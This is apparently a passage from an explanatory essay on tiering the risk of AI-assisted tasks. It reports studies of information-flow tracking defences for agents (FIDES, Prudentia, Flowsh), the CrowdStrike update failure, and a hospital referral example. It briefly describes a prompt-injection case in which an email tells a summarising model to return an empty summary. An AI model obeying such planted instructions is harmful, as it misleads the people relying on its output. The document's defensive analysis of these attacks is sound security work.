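| Ordinary agent, no tracking rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with tracking rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES with tracking rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

The protection was complete in this test, but much of the work was lost. FIDES recovered much of that work except in travel, where the rules already allowed many actions and GPT-4o handled the extra steps poorly. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%.

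An agent can also take the rules into account when planning, if it is given them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built such an agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it finished 59% of tasks without asking a person for anything, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an agent that asked before every consequential action.

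Prudentia can also prompt its user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but a careless endorsement then lets through ten actions instead of one.

Tracking is much better at stopping attackers than mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent errors such as invented facts or a misread task. If a model summarises a genuine letter from a trusted doctor and leaves out the tumour it mentions, every label is correct but the summary is still dangerous. An attacker can also corrupt a summary without triggering any forbidden action, for example with an email that tells the second model to return an empty summary. An organisation could deal with both problems by labelling every AI-written summary as unverified until it passes an independent check.

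### An update that skipped the strict checks

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike had an expensive failure of separation. Its Falcon software watches customers' computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. The company tested new code extensively, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, which define the suspicious behaviour the code should detect, had to pass an automatic validator and then went out without a staged release. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* also reports that content updates didn't get the same tests and reviews as software.

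The company used the lighter route because it needed to respond quickly to new attacks. It also regarded the content as "configuration data" and "not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate, but the kernel driver read the content and acted on it.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between a definitions file, which stated that one type of content could use 21 inputs, and the code, which supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the early updates accepted any value for the 21st. The update of 19 July required a specific value, so the driver tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but needed until 29 July to get about 99% of its Windows installations back online.

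The validator should have caught this, but it was not an independent check. Although it was a separate program, it used the same definitions file that contained the mistake, so it also expected 21 inputs. The company trusted the update partly because four earlier ones had worked, but none of those had tested the 21st input.

Under the inheritance rule, the content update would have been in the same tier as the driver from the start. CrowdStrike could then have given updates stricter checks or made the driver tolerate a bad one. It has since done both. The driver now checks that an input exists before reading it, which is a form of segregation. New updates go to a small group of computers first, and customers can choose when to accept them. A staged release takes longer than sending an update to everyone at once, but far less time than putting the update through the full process for code.

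### A hospital appointments office

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent three jobs in its appointments office. It summarises referral letters from family doctors, sorts the list of new referrals with urgent ones first, and texts patients appointment reminders. A triage nurse works down the list, reads each summary and decides how soon the patient needs to be seen.

If the nurse thinks a cancer patient's case is routine and the patient waits four months as a result, the harm may be irreversible, so the triage decision is high-stakes. Yet all three jobs look like clerical work when they are rated one at a time.

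| Task | Rated by itself | How a serious decision depends on it | Tier under the inheritance rule | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise letters | Low | The nurse relies on the summary | High | A separate search of the original letters for warning signs |
| Order the list | Low | The order determines when the nurse reaches a case | High | A time limit on how long any referral can wait unread |
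| Remind patients of routine appointments | Low | No serious decision depends on it | Low | Nothing needed |
| Remind patients of urgent appointments | Low | A missed visit delays urgent care | High | A phone call to anyone who hasn't confirmed |

The summaries and the list need different checks. A nurse who reads the full letter will usually notice a bad summary, but won't reach a letter wrongly placed at the bottom of a three-week backlog until weeks later. For the list, a simple program could move any referral to the top if nobody has read it after two working days. An ordering mistake would then delay a referral by at most about two working days, provided the nurse can keep up.

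The agent should have separate permissions for each of its three jobs. The part that reads letters handles text from outside the hospital, so it should only be able to write a summary. The part that orders the list may move a referral but never delete or close one. The part that sends reminders needs the patient's phone number and the appointment time, and should fill in a fixed message that mentions no illness.

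For each summary, the hospital should log the original letter, the model version, and who opened the summary before which decision. If one version turns out to have left out drug allergies, staff can then trace the affected patients. The summary should stay out of the permanent medical record until a person has checked it against the letter. Otherwise, a surgeon might rely on it two years later without the appointments office knowing.

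Tomašev and colleagues warn of a related problem when agents pass work to each other. Each agent may carry out a harmless-looking request without considering its purpose, so a small misunderstanding spreads down the chain. The hospital could reduce this risk by labeling each job it gives the agent with the tier of the final decision.

Ratings go out of date, so the hospital should decide in advance what will prompt a new one. The triggers should include a new use for the summaries, such as planning operations, and a change of model or instructions. If the log shows that nurses have stopped opening the original letters that the search sends them, the check is no longer happening, and the summaries should go back to the high tier that day.

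### Whether the low tier ends up empty

An organisation that applies the rule strictly may find that almost every task feeds into a serious decision. If every task is in the top tier, reviewers will again spread their time evenly. Makers of medical software have had this problem. Jama Software, which sells tools to them, describes earlier changes to IEC 62304's classes as an attempt to stop manufacturers "consistently ending up in class C". Europe's Rule 11 has drawn the same complaint.

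Agents that track data have a similar problem, which specialists call label creep. Each time an agent receives sensitive information, its later work is labelled sensitive too. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in jobs of 20 steps shared among several agents. Keeping the sensitive steps together in a few agents reduced the spread, as did using more agents, though adding agents could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels. An independent check serves that purpose in a tiering scheme.

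The simulation counted every sensitive step as a loss, even though a real system would allow many of them. Experiments with working agents give a better idea of how much is lost. In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) tested a Microsoft system that tracks what an agent reads and writes when it runs commands. They ran GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of 17 office tasks and compared tracking with simpler safeguards.

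| Safeguard | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no limits on access | 96% | 6.7 | 94% | 100% |
| Moderate limits on access | 76% | 5.7 | 76% | 8% |
| Strict limits on access | 47% | 0 | 47% | 0% |
| Crude tracking | 61% | 1.8 | 35% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88% | 1.2 | 59% | 0% |

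The first row, with approvals, is close to a uniform safeguard, since a person has to approve any action that the system can't guarantee is safe. Flowsh completed slightly fewer tasks but needed less than a fifth of the approvals. Strict limits on access stopped every attack without requiring any approvals, but the agent could do only half the work. Crude tracking, which treated the output of every command as both untrusted and private, did worse than Flowsh in every respect except security. So the number of approvals and the amount of work completed depend heavily on how precisely the system tracks the data.

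Kim and colleagues assumed a perfect approver who refused every attack and allowed everything else, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. That assumption favors the systems that ask most often, because a real person would probably make more mistakes with 6.7 requests per task than with 1.2, though nobody has tested this with Flowsh.

The average also combines very different results for different kinds of data. Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 24 runs in which the data was either trusted or public, but only 6 of the 27 in which it was both untrusted and private. Referral letters come from outside the hospital and contain medical details, so the hospital should expect results closer to the second figure.

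#### What a good check recovers

We can roughly estimate how much time an independent check could save. Suppose the office gets 400 referrals a week, of which 20 are urgent, and the summary leaves out the sign of urgency in 2% of the urgent cases. The nurse takes four minutes to read a letter and one to read a summary, and always recognises an urgent case from the letter. The office also sends 1,000 reminders, which take half a minute each to check.

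The hospital adds a simple search of the original letters for warning signs, such as unexplained weight loss. The search flags 100 letters a week, including 19 of the 20 urgent ones, and the nurse reads those in full. The nurse also reads 15 of the others, chosen at random, to measure how often the summaries go wrong. Staff spend half an hour phoning urgent patients who haven't confirmed.

| Scheme | Staff hours a week | Urgent cases missed a year |
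|---|---|---|
| Rate every task by itself, so the nurse reads only summaries | 7 | 21 |
| Limit the agent's access and change nothing else | 7 | 21 |
| Apply the inheritance rule without independent checks | 27 | 0 |
| Check every letter and every reminder | 35 | 0 |
| Apply the inheritance rule with independent checks | 13 | 1 |

Limits on access are worth having because they would stop the agent from deleting referrals or leaking records, but they wouldn't help when a summary leaves out a sentence. The inheritance rule alone takes less work than checking everything, because routine reminders stay rated as low-stakes. With the checks, the hospital keeps about 14 of the 20 hours that the summaries could save and misses one urgent case a year instead of 21.

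That result depends on the search and the summary failing on different letters. The search misses 52 urgent letters a year, and the summary gets 21 wrong. If both fail on faint scans, nearly all 21 could go uncaught. The hospital should test the search on letters that the summary got wrong. It could run the agent on 3,000 old urgent letters, which would produce about 60 bad summaries. If the search flagged all 60 letters, the 3/*n* rule would put its miss rate on such letters below about 5%.

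Inheritance also causes fewer problems if the top tier doesn't ban AI. If the hospital banned AI from all high-stakes work, inheritance would rule out AI summaries altogether. An inherited tier can instead determine how much evidence and checking a task needs, with bans only where no check works or where checking takes more work than the AI saves. For example, if the search for warning signs failed its test, the nurse should go back to reading the letters.
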